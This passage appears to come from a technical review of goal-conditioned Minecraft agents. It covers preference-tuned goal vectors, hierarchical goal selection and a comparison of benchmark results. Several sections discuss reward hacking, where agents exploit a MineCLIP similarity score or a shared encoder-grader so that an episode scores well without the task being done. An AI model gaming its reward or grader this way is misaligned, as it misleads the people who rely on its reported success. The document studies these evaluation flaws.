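At the start, $g$ equals $g_{\text{ref}}$, so $\Delta$ is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If a new vector makes each of the winner's 200 actions 1% more likely and leaves the loser's unchanged, $\Delta$ is about 2 and the loss falls to 0.26. Very small changes at each step can therefore lower the loss substantially.

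Preference tuning depends heavily on the losing trajectories. When Zhao and colleagues tuned the vector only to imitate the winners, success at mining obsidian fell from 42.0% to 18.2%. When they used the preference loss, it rose from 42.0% to 57.2%. Preference tuning restores the information about failures that hindsight relabeling discards. In the earlier cow example, a fifth of the successful players had stood still, but so had everyone who failed, so comparing the two groups clearly favors walking.

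### Results on 17 tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on STEVE-1 and on GROOT, which takes a reference clip as its goal. They evaluated each tuned vector in the scenes used for tuning and in changed ones, with different worlds, biomes, tools or object positions. The averages below are the paper's, and the medians follow from its results for individual tasks, leaving out those with no successes to start from:

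| Agent and setting | Average relative gain | Median relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| GROOT, familiar | 72.0% | 34% |
| GROOT, changed | 73.8% | 21% |
| STEVE-1, familiar | 81.6% | 30% |
| STEVE-1, changed | 36.9% | 33% |

A few very low starting success rates inflate the average gains. GROOT's largest gain in familiar settings, 517%, was a rise in success from 1.2% to 7.4%. STEVE-1 stayed at 0% on two tasks, and its success on another fell from 2.9% to 1.0%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a policy that sometimes succeeds, since otherwise there are no good trajectories to prefer. The method also requires tuning a separate vector for every task.

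The comparison with full fine-tuning covers only GROOT, on six tasks. In changed settings, the tuned vector did better on all six, by 13.4% on average. In familiar settings, full fine-tuning did better on three and tied on one. Zhao and colleagues' table shows that full fine-tuning still improved on the original policy in all six changed settings, although they write that it often harms generalization. LoRA can also limit overfitting. It trained 393,000 added weights on the same preferences and beat the tuned vector on two of the six tasks in changed settings.

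In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues had the JARVIS-1 planner direct GROOT in crafting five wooden items from scratch, first with ordinary goals and then with tuned ones. Success on the hardest item rose from 37.8% to 64.9%, and on the next hardest from 60.8% to 80.7%. The planner and GROOT's weights stayed the same, so many of the original failures must have come from the choice of goal vector, though without this comparison they would have looked like a lack of skill in GROOT.

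### What it means to beat the best prompt

To check that tuning did more than repair a badly chosen prompt, Zhao and colleagues started from five different prompts for collecting wood. With each of the five tuned vectors, the policy collected more wood than with the best prompt that people had selected, including when tuning started from a strong prompt. This extends the earlier finding about wording, since even a well-chosen description may not produce the vector that gives the policy's best performance.

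However, the test covers only one task, and the comparison favors tuning because the tuned vectors benefited from hundreds of scored attempts. A fairer comparison would use the same number of attempts to choose from a large set of sentences or clips. It might show that some of the advantage comes from the feedback rather than from the freedom to use vectors that no sentence produces.

The tuned vector is "better" according to the ranking of trajectories used to tune it. In most of these experiments, that ranking came from the game's reward, so a scalar signal again shapes behavior. Zhao and colleagues stress that the reward only determines which trajectories are preferred and is never a target for the policy. But if the reward counts logs, tuning still moves the vector toward behavior that collects more logs, even if the person who asked for a tree wanted one log and the forest left intact.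 If a designer ranked the trajectories by MineCLIP similarity instead, the preferred ones could include false positives.

The search has less room to exploit an error than ordinary reinforcement learning because it changes only 512 numbers over a few rounds, and the frozen policy has to be able to produce the behavior. The game's count of collected items is also far more reliable than a similarity score. These are good reasons to expect fewer exploits, but they depend on the ranking as well as the method.

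Human ranking would avoid a hand-written reward, but Zhao and colleagues tried it on only one task, climbing a hill, with 40 preferred and 40 rejected attempts. They scored the results with TrueSkill, a system that estimates skill from comparisons. After tuning, GROOT's score rose from 24.8 to 26.0 in familiar settings, with an uncertainty of about 0.9 on each score, and from 25.1 to 26.0 in changed settings, with an uncertainty of about 1.2 on each. Increases this small are weak evidence that tuning helped.

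### Reinforcement learning over goals

A tuned vector stays the same for a whole attempt. In *Pre-Training Goal-Based Models for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024) instead use reinforcement learning to train an upper-level policy that chooses a new goal every 100 steps, or five seconds. The lower-level policy in their method, PTGM, is trained beforehand, much like STEVE-1, and stays fixed while the upper level learns.

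To make the choice manageable, they sort goals from recorded play into 100 clusters and let the upper level pick only the goal at the center of a cluster. Another network learns from the recordings which clusters players headed for next. The upper level then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\left(\sum_{i=kt}^{k(t+1)-1} R(s_i,a_i) \;-\; \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^p(\cdot \mid s_{kt})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{kt})\big)\right)\right],$$

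where $k$ is the 100 steps for which each goal lasts and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The inner sum adds up the reward during those steps. The KL term measures how far the upper level's choices, $\pi_\theta$, are from the players' habits, $\pi^p$, and $\alpha$ sets how much that costs.

In Minecraft, $R$ combines a bonus of 1 when the agent succeeds with a MineCLIP similarity reward for the task description. PTGM therefore uses both a goal-conditioned policy and a similarity reward, and the problem that goal conditioning removed from the lower level can return in the upper level. If MineCLIP gives a high score whenever a spider is in view, the upper level has some incentive to pick goals that keep the spider in view instead of goals that lead the agent to kill it.

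The design limits this because the upper level makes only 5 to 20 choices in an episode, all from real moments of play, so it can't search for an odd camera angle frame by frame. The success bonus also encourages the agent to finish the task. PTGM was the only method compared that reached good success rates on all five Minecraft tasks, including mining iron ore, within about a million steps. STEVE-1, which received no training on these tasks, was good at cutting trees but not at the other four. Yuan and colleagues tested the effects of the clusters, the KL penalty and the length of each goal, but not of the MineCLIP reward, so it is unclear whether that reward helped or occasionally misled the agent.

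Without clustering, PTGM's upper level had to output all 512 numbers of a goal, and it failed. It also failed in a simulated kitchen, where a goal has only 21 numbers. Yuan and colleagues explain that the upper level must learn to output vectors that resemble real goals, because the lower level behaves sensibly only for those. This is a problem for the theory behind preference tuning, which assumes that the frozen policy behaves coherently for every goal vector. In practice, Zhao and colleagues start from a real prompt and calculate how each change to the vector will affect the policy's actions. PTGM's upper level has to find working vectors by trial and error, which may be why preference tuning succeeded with unrestricted vectors and PTGM did not.

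With only 10 clusters, none of the central goals showed tree-chopping. The agent still occasionally cut down a tree by using goals that showed someone attacking other blocks, but training didn't make it more reliable. With 5,000 clusters, it learned well, though somewhat more slowly.

Later work replaces the upper-level policy with a much simpler search that still selects whatever earns the most reward. *Pre-Trained Multi-Goal Transformers with Prompt Optimization for Efficient Online Adaptation* (Yuan et al., 2024) trains a policy on sequences of goals and then uses a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that tries several options and increasingly favors the ones that do best. The options are goal sequences, each scored by the total reward of an episode. *Enhancing Pre-Trained Decision Transformers with Prompt-Tuning Bandits* (2025) applies a similar search to pieces of recorded demonstrations,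 again without changing the policy.

### Can a person still read the goal?

Someone who wants to know what PTGM's upper level has asked for can watch the clip at the center of the chosen cluster. Yuan and colleagues show clusters that match recognizable activities such as tree-chopping, mining and building. But their own tests suggest that the clip is a poor guide to what the policy will do. They gave the lower-level policy two of these goals in situations with different targets in front of it:

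| Goal clip | Success with each target |
|---|---|
| Attacking a sheep | Kill a sheep 82%, a pig 36%, a chicken 94% |
| Building a house | Place a block 65%, collect water 16%, collect wool 44% |

Yuan and colleagues point out that placing a block, filling a bucket and shearing a sheep all require a right-click. The policy seems to treat the house-building vector as something closer to "use the item in your hand on whatever is in front of you". This makes the goal more versatile, which is why 100 clusters are enough. But if the upper level learned to select this vector for collecting wool, someone who watched its clip would expect the agent to build a house.

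A vector produced by preference tuning doesn't come with a clip. Zhao and colleagues call the goal space semantically meaningful, but they don't test whether a person could tell what behavior a tuned vector specifies. They also applied the method to OpenVLA, a robot policy that takes written instructions, by tuning the embeddings of the words in the instruction. The method matched or outperformed two other ways of improving the policy after training. However, the tuned embeddings no longer have to correspond to any words.

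One could look up the recorded clips closest to a tuned vector, but MineCLIP's space may not be organized well enough for this. When Li and colleagues plotted MineCLIP features from four tasks (collecting logs, seeds, dirt and stone), the tasks were thoroughly mixed together. Such plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, which can hide real differences. But Yuan and colleagues had a related problem, and added the players' actions to the MineCLIP embeddings before clustering because this separated different behaviors better.

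Most tuned vectors also helped in other biomes or with other tools, which is indirect evidence that they represent more than a route memorized from the three scenes used for tuning. These gains don't show which behaviors a vector specifies. A vector tuned to collect wood might also make the agent ignore an approaching zombie, if ignoring zombies went with higher scores in the ranked attempts. Testing this would require comparing what the policy does near a zombie when using the vector from before and after tuning.

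## How reliably these agents do what they are asked

Tuning a goal vector can raise an agent's success rate, but what that rate means depends on the definition of success and where the agent starts. STEVE-1's results vary widely for this reason. It completed nearly every task in its developers' tests, but in another team's 2026 test, it mined the requested block in one episode of 200 when given the request as text.

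### STEVE-1's own tests

Lifshitz and colleagues tested STEVE-1 on 13 early-game tasks and report that it "robustly" completes 12 of them. Eleven of the 13 tasks are single short activities, such as chopping a tree, digging, swimming or opening the inventory. The other two are the tower and plank sequences described earlier.

Their most solid evidence comes from the game's own records. In each 2.5-minute episode, they recorded how far the agent got from its starting point, and the most dirt, logs and seeds it held at any moment. They compared STEVE-1, instructed by text, with VPT without a goal and with a version of VPT that Baker and colleagues had trained to take text instructions:

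| | STEVE-1 compared with VPT without a goal | STEVE-1 compared with text-conditioned VPT |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 75 times as much | 3.3 times |
| Wood | 4.9 times | 4.4 times |
| Seeds | 22 times | 8.1 times |
| Distance | 4.3 times | 2.2 times |

The right-hand column probably understates the improvement, because Baker and colleagues' episodes lasted five minutes. The 75-fold increase in dirt is less impressive than it sounds, because VPT rarely collects dirt without a goal and even modest digging produces a large ratio. If the figure refers to the 26.7 blocks that STEVE-1 collected with the long dirt prompt, VPT averaged only about 0.36 blocks. The wood result is more informative, since VPT already chops trees.

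When an instruction didn't involve an item, STEVE-1 also collected less of that item than VPT did without a goal. For example, it gathered fewer logs when told to break a flower. This is good evidence that the goal redirects the agent, because an agent that was only more active would have collected more of everything.

These numbers are imprecise, however, because the team ran only 10 episodes for each instruction and 110 for VPT without a goal. The 95% confidence interval for the long dirt prompt is 19.9 to 33.5 blocks, so the 75-fold increase could be from about 56-fold to 94-fold even if VPT's average were exactly right. Ten episodes are also too few to establish reliability, since an agent that succeeds in all ten could still have a true success rate as low as 69%, at 95% confidence.

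STEVE-1's abilities also depend heavily on the starting situation. Lifshitz and colleagues list further tasks it can do and the conditions each requires. It can hit a sheep, a pig or a cow if it is already close to the animal and looking at it. It can make a wooden pickaxe if it has the materials and is looking at a crafting table already placed in the world. It struggles to craft a boat or a bookcase, and can't obtain a diamond or build a house. The list is useful, but a success shows much less about the agent's ability when someone has to set up the right situation first.

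### When the goal and the grade come from the same encoder

The game doesn't record whether an agent looked at the sky or went swimming in a form that the team could easily count. For the 11 single activities, they therefore also used an automatic score based on MineCLIP. If $z$ is the goal embedding and $E_v$ is MineCLIP's video encoder, the score for an episode is

$$d(z) = \min_t \Big[1 - \mathrm{sim}\big(E_v(o_{t-15}, \dots, o_t),\, z\big)\Big],$$

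which is the smallest distance between the goal and any 16-frame stretch of the episode. A low score means that the agent's video closely resembled the goal at least once.

The team gave STEVE-1 each of the 11 goals in turn and measured how close each set of episodes came to every goal. They set no fixed distance that counted as success. Ideally, the agent gets closest to the swimming clip when its goal is to swim. With visual goals, this held for nine of the 11 activities.

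The score uses only the best moment of 3,000, so an agent that swims for one second and then leaves the water can score as well as one that swims throughout. A more serious problem is that MineCLIP is used both to encode the goal and to score the result. Suppose it gives nearly the same vector to chopping a tree and to standing in front of one. If STEVE-1 receives a chopping clip, walks up to a trunk and stops, its distance from the goal is almost zero and the episode gets an excellent score. Comparing goals doesn't reveal the error either, because an agent told to swim or dig probably spends less time facing trunks.

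With text goals, the score measures distance from the vector that the prior produced, so it may also not reflect the prior's errors in translating the text. The score is therefore a reasonable test of whether the policy reaches its goal vector, but a poor test of whether the policy does what the person asked.

Lifshitz and colleagues checked the score by watching the same videos and judging what the agent had achieved. They warn that these judgments are subjective, but the comparison is still informative:

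| Activities confused | MineCLIP score | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Digging and getting dirt | Yes | No |
| Swimming and going underwater | Yes | Yes |
| Breaking leaves and breaking wood | No | Yes |
| Swimming and exploring | No | Yes |

The score missed two of the three confusions that people saw, as expected from a shared error. It also showed a confusion that hardly matters, because digging a hole usually yields dirt.

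Neither check matches the claim of 12 out of 13. If both multi-step sequences count as completed, the MineCLIP score gives 11 and the human review gives 10. The claim is probably based on a looser standard, such as whether the agent usually does the task when asked, even if a different goal makes it do that task more often.

### One hundred tasks, compared with default behavior

Cai and colleagues tested STEVE-1 on a much broader benchmark when they evaluated GROOT-2. It has 100 Minecraft tasks in eight families, and they ran each task 30 times. They also tested VPT without a goal, which shows how often the agent's default behavior happens to complete the task. These are the average success rates, in percent. The bottom row weights each family by its number of tasks:

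| Family (number of tasks) | VPT, no goal | STEVE-1, text | STEVE-1, video | GROOT-2, text | GROOT-2, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat (16) | 11 | 12 | 15 | 40 | 37 |
| Hunting (10) | 20 | 9 | 10 | 43 | 48 |
| Riding (4) | 7 | 54 | 38 | 46 | 51 |
| Breeding (8) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 22 | 20 |
| Crafting (20) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 18 | 27 |
| Mining (20) | 7 | 6 | 10 | 37 | 36 |
| Interacting (10) | 21 | 53 | 40 | 55 | 63 |
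| Planting (12) | 22 | 33 | 43 | 75 | 77 |
| All (100) | 11 | 17 | 18 | 40 | 43 |

STEVE-1's advantage over VPT comes almost entirely from riding, interacting and planting. On the other 74 tasks, it averages about 7% with text goals and about 10% with video goals, compared with 8% for VPT without any goal.

Giving STEVE-1 an instruction seems to make it worse at hunting. VPT succeeds twice as often without knowing which animal to hunt, and the gap is large compared with the reported uncertainty of 2 to 4 points. One possible reason is that VPT already hunts animals by default, and guidance suppresses some of the skills this requires. A 0.8-second goal clip can also show the blow but not the chase. STEVE-1's tendency to attack the nearest animal may also matter. The success rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

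The results also complicate Lifshitz and colleagues' finding that visual goals often work better than text. Text did better than video in riding and interacting tasks but worse in planting tasks. However, there are only four riding tasks, and the riding scores have an uncertainty of 8 to 9 points for each kind of goal.

GROOT-2 does better than STEVE-1 in nearly every task family, but its developers chose the comparison. The two agents also differ in architecture, training data and labels, not only in the form of their goals.

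### When the target starts out of view

Seo and Yoon set a harder test, in which agents had to mine a particular block, hunt a particular animal or place a block on a particular target. The target started out of view, with objects of other types nearby. Each task had ten types of target, three of which were missing from the training data, and each agent had 200 attempts per task.

They count an attempt as a "clean success" only if the agent completes the task without breaking a block of another type, killing a bystander or placing a block off target. An agent that kills a bystander sheep and then the requested cow has failed. They also report interaction precision, the share of an agent's interactions that involved the right type. Each cell below gives clean success followed by interaction precision:

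| Agent | Goal | Mine | Hunt | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | Text | 0.5% / 9% | 5.5% / 18% | 0% / 4% |
| STEVE-1 | Video | 2% / 21% | 4% / 16% | 0% / 0% |
| GROOT | Video | 1% / 12% | 4% / 13% | 0% / 0% |
| JARVIS-VLA | Text | 8% / 73% | 16.5% / 47% | 8.5% / 52% |
| ROCKET-2 | Mask on the current view | 5% / 58% | 20% / 44% | 1.5% / 4% |
| ROCKET-2 | Masked image from another world | 23.5% / 74% | 18.5% / 56% | 22.5% / 57% |
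| Attacca | Masked image from another world | 39% / 78% | 47.5% / 73% | 47% / 58% |

JARVIS-VLA is a vision-language-action model that plays with keyboard and mouse. Its precision in mining is high, meaning that it usually hits the right type of block, so its low success rate must have another cause, such as failing to find the target or to finish the job. STEVE-1 has both low precision and a low success rate. Roughly four-fifths or more of its interactions in mining and hunting involved the wrong type of object.

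This pattern fits Seo and Yoon's explanation that STEVE-1 is weak at recognizing particular objects across environments. Short or careless prompts are not the cause. For coal, they gave STEVE-1 a list of four equivalent commands, much like the long prompts that had worked well in the original tests. Its video goals showed a person doing the same task with the same type of target.

STEVE-1 did much better when the target was a tree. Seo and Yoon also tested a sequence of tasks that starts with mining an oak log and continues with diamond ore. With a video goal, STEVE-1 got the log in 58% of 50 attempts, about the same as the 56% for ROCKET-2 with a masked image from another world. With a text goal, STEVE-1 got the log in 16%. It went on to mine the diamond ore in 2% of attempts with either kind of goal. The result with logs suggests that Seo and Yoon had a working version of STEVE-1 and that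 its failures elsewhere come from the tasks.

### Why the results are so far apart

The original tasks mostly involved things that are easy to find. An agent that needs dirt can look down and dig, and any tree will do for wood. Seo and Yoon's tasks require one type of object among several, and the agent has to find it first. STEVE-1's training goals were taken from at most ten seconds later in the gameplay, so a player's minute-long search for coal would mostly provide examples in which the player is walking and the goal clip shows more walking.

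The measures also differ. An agent that collects 20 blocks of dirt does well on the original count even if it also kills a passing pig. In Seo and Yoon's hunting task, killing one bystander rules out a clean success. Lifshitz and colleagues report multiples relative to VPT, so an agent can improve 20-fold on a very low baseline and still fail most of the time. Seo and Yoon report how often the agent completes the task.

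Each team also tested its agent under conditions that suited it. Lifshitz and colleagues adjusted prompts and guidance on the same kinds of collection task for which they reported results. Attacca's training data shows people searching for a target, approaching it and interacting with it, the same actions its tests require.

Seo and Yoon tried to make the comparison fairer by training the other agents on the same recordings, about 285,000 frames or four hours of play. Each agent started from its released weights and kept its own training method. The table's results all come from these retrained versions. The extra training clearly helped ROCKET-2, whose success at mining with images from other worlds rose from 0.5% to 23.5%. They report no such comparison for STEVE-1, so it's unclear whether the training helped it, had no effect or damaged its existing abilities.

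### Where longer tasks break down

*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested STEVE-1 on 12 chains of dependent tasks, such as collecting wood, crafting planks and then making tools. It scored agents by the share of stages completed, so an agent got credit for early stages even if it never finished a chain. On average, STEVE-1 completed 8.4% of stages and VPT completed 4.1%. An agent that did nothing completed 1.5%, apparently because some stages can pass without any action.

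STEVE-1's advantage over VPT didn't hold everywhere. On the three chains chosen for diversity, VPT completed 5.2% of stages and STEVE-1 completed 1.9%. The size of the advantage also depends on the VPT model, since VPT loaded from the STEVE-1 checkpoint averaged only 2.3%.

Most attempts ended early. In 42 attempts that included collecting wood, STEVE-1 and two similar controllers each reached the plank-crafting stage 20 to 23 times. They reached the next stage, crafting sticks, at most 14 times, and the crafting table at most twice. We can learn almost nothing from these results about whether the agents could use a pickaxe, because they so rarely got the chance to make one. Song and colleagues make the same point about low final scores in general.

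Adding a planner reduced the share of stages agents completed in this benchmark. JARVIS-1 completed 7.5% of stages with its controller alone, but no more than 2.8% with any of five language models as its planner. Optimus-1 fell from 8.1% to at most 4.9%. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' results, where better planners greatly increased success. Their setup let the agent craft and smelt with a single command, which may explain part of the difference, since a good plan helps little if the controller can't carry out its first few steps.

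### What has replaced STEVE-1

By late 2026, the strongest agents in these comparisons no longer receive a video-text embedding as their goal. Attacca's goal is a picture with a mask over the target. Others adapt a large vision-language model, which takes the instruction as text alongside the current image. The network can then process the words and image together, whereas an embedding first reduces the instruction to a single vector that has to work in every scene.

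Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *HiSTEVE 1.0*, describe an agent of this kind. GPT-4o selects the next short task, and a model with seven billion parameters carries it out with mouse and keyboard. They tested it on MineStudio Bench, which has 20 tasks with three attempts each, and on a larger set of tasks called OpenHA. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *GROW*, trained another seven-billion-parameter model and tested it on more than 800 tasks. The success rates, in percent, show how far STEVE-1 has fallen behind:

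| Test | VPT | STEVE-1 | JARVIS-VLA | New agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineStudio Bench | 10.0 | 10.0 | 53.3 | HiSTEVE: 85.0 |
| OpenHA | 4.8 | 4.4 | 24.9 | HiSTEVE: 37.4 |
| GROW's tests, finding and mining blocks | 6.0 | 8.0 | 30.0 | GROW: 59.6 |
| GROW's tests, crafting and smelting | 0.8 | 3.2 | 25.1 | GROW: 68.4 |
| GROW's tests, combat | 3.6 | 3.9 | 18.5 | GROW: 49.0 |

STEVE-1 and VPT have similar scores in every row. On MineStudio Bench, both succeed six times out of 60, and their success counts match in each of its four families. On the larger tests, the differences are small and neither agent is consistently ahead. STEVE-1's goals therefore seem to add very little to VPT's default behavior across broad collections of tasks, although they clearly help with the activities STEVE-1 was originally tested on.

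The new agents also use reinforcement learning, but their rewards come from the state of the game. Wu and colleagues give a reward of 1 when the agent succeeds, for example when the requested item appears in the inventory or the requested enemy dies, and 0 otherwise. They used only eight tasks in this stage of training. Tang and colleagues reward confirmed completion and progress, and penalize failure and taking too long. Neither reward depends on how closely the agent's video matches a sentence. However, both require a way to check success, which MineCLIP was meant to make unnecessary.

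Long tasks are still difficult. HiSTEVE reached the final goal in 42.9% of attempts at gathering resources and crafting, 28.6% of attempts at tasks that involve exploration and memory, and 14.3% of attempts at each of the last two groups, open-ended tasks and tasks that require recovering from a setback. STEVE-1 scored 0.7% on exploration and memory and 0% on the other three groups.

Recognizing success from video remains difficult too. Tang and colleagues tested how well models can tell from a few recent frames whether a short task is complete. The frames covered 0.8 seconds, the same length as STEVE-1's goal clips. They used 4,674 examples from human play, half of them showing completed tasks:

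| Model | Accuracy | Unfinished tasks judged complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 20.1% |
| Tang and colleagues' trained detector | 86.3% | 14.0% |

Even the specialized detector judges about one in seven unfinished tasks to be complete. HiSTEVE therefore uses it only to decide when to stop and check, and the planner's side of the system then rechecks the recent images. Longer videos might improve the general-purpose models' accuracy, but the result suggests that grading agents automatically from short clips may be unreliable, even with much better models than MineCLIP.

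### Is the form of the goal responsible?

The newer agents' success doesn't show that text or masked images are better goals than video-text embeddings. The version of STEVE-1 in GROW's tests has 248 million parameters, while JARVIS-VLA and GROW each have seven billion, about 28 times as many. The larger models also learned about language and images from far more varied data before they played Minecraft.

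HiSTEVE shows how much a change unrelated to the goal can affect success. Moving the mouse turns the camera during normal play but moves a cursor when a menu is open. Tang and colleagues gave the model separate symbols and scaling weights for these two kinds of movement, and success on MineStudio Bench rose from 41.1% to 80.7%. The instructions were the same kind of text before and after, so a reader comparing HiSTEVE with STEVE-1 could easily attribute the improvement to the form of the goal when it came from the controls.

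Testing the same policy with text goals and with video goals avoids these problems. STEVE-1 averages 17% with text and 18% with video on Cai and colleagues' benchmark, and GROOT-2 averages 40% and 43%. The gap is much larger for getting an oak log, at 16% and 58%. But STEVE-1 turns both text and video into vectors in MineCLIP's space, so this comparison tests the prior and the choice of clip, not whether another kind of goal would work better than a MineCLIP vector.

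ROCKET-2 provides a similar comparison for masked images. Its success rate at mining was 5% when the goal was a mask on the current view and 23.5% when it was a masked picture from another world. For placing blocks, the rates were 1.5% and 22.5%. The main reason for the gap is that software can't put a mask on a target that isn't in view yet. The current view did slightly better in hunting, where animals often wander into view. These results don't show which picture represents the target better, because they depend largely on when a goal is available.

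Seo and Yoon conclude that a masked image is well suited to goal-directed control, because ROCKET-2, given such images as goals, beat the text- and video-based agents after all were trained on the same recordings in the final stage. That comparison does not control for the agents' size, design or earlier training. Attacca and the retrained ROCKET-2 are matched much more closely, but they receive the same goal images, so the difference in their results reflects how Seo and Yoon trained and extended the policy.

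The variants of OpenHA, another agent in Tang and colleagues' comparison, may come closer to isolating the effect of the goal's form, since their names suggest that they differ in what the planner passes to the controller. On the OpenHA tasks, LatentHA averaged 13.0%, MotionHA 13.6%, TextVLA 21.7% and GroundingHA 23.9%. If the variants otherwise match, words and marked objects worked better than a hidden vector, but the scores alone can't establish that the variants match.

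None of these comparisons tests a similarity reward against an embedded goal under the same conditions. The benchmarks used for GROOT-2, Attacca and MC-EvoBench include no agent trained on a similarity reward. Lifshitz and colleagues couldn't run STEVE-1 in MineDojo, where Fan and colleagues had trained their agents, because the two systems use incompatible actions.

A fair test would start two agents from the same VPT weights and give them the same controls, encoder and instructions. One would train on recorded play with embedded goals, while the other would practice in the game to increase its similarity score. Researchers would judge success from the game's own records. They would also have to decide how to account for practice, because only the reward-trained agent gets to try the tasks. Recording MineCLIP's score alongside real success would show whether either agent had learned to produce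 video that matches the instruction without carrying it out.
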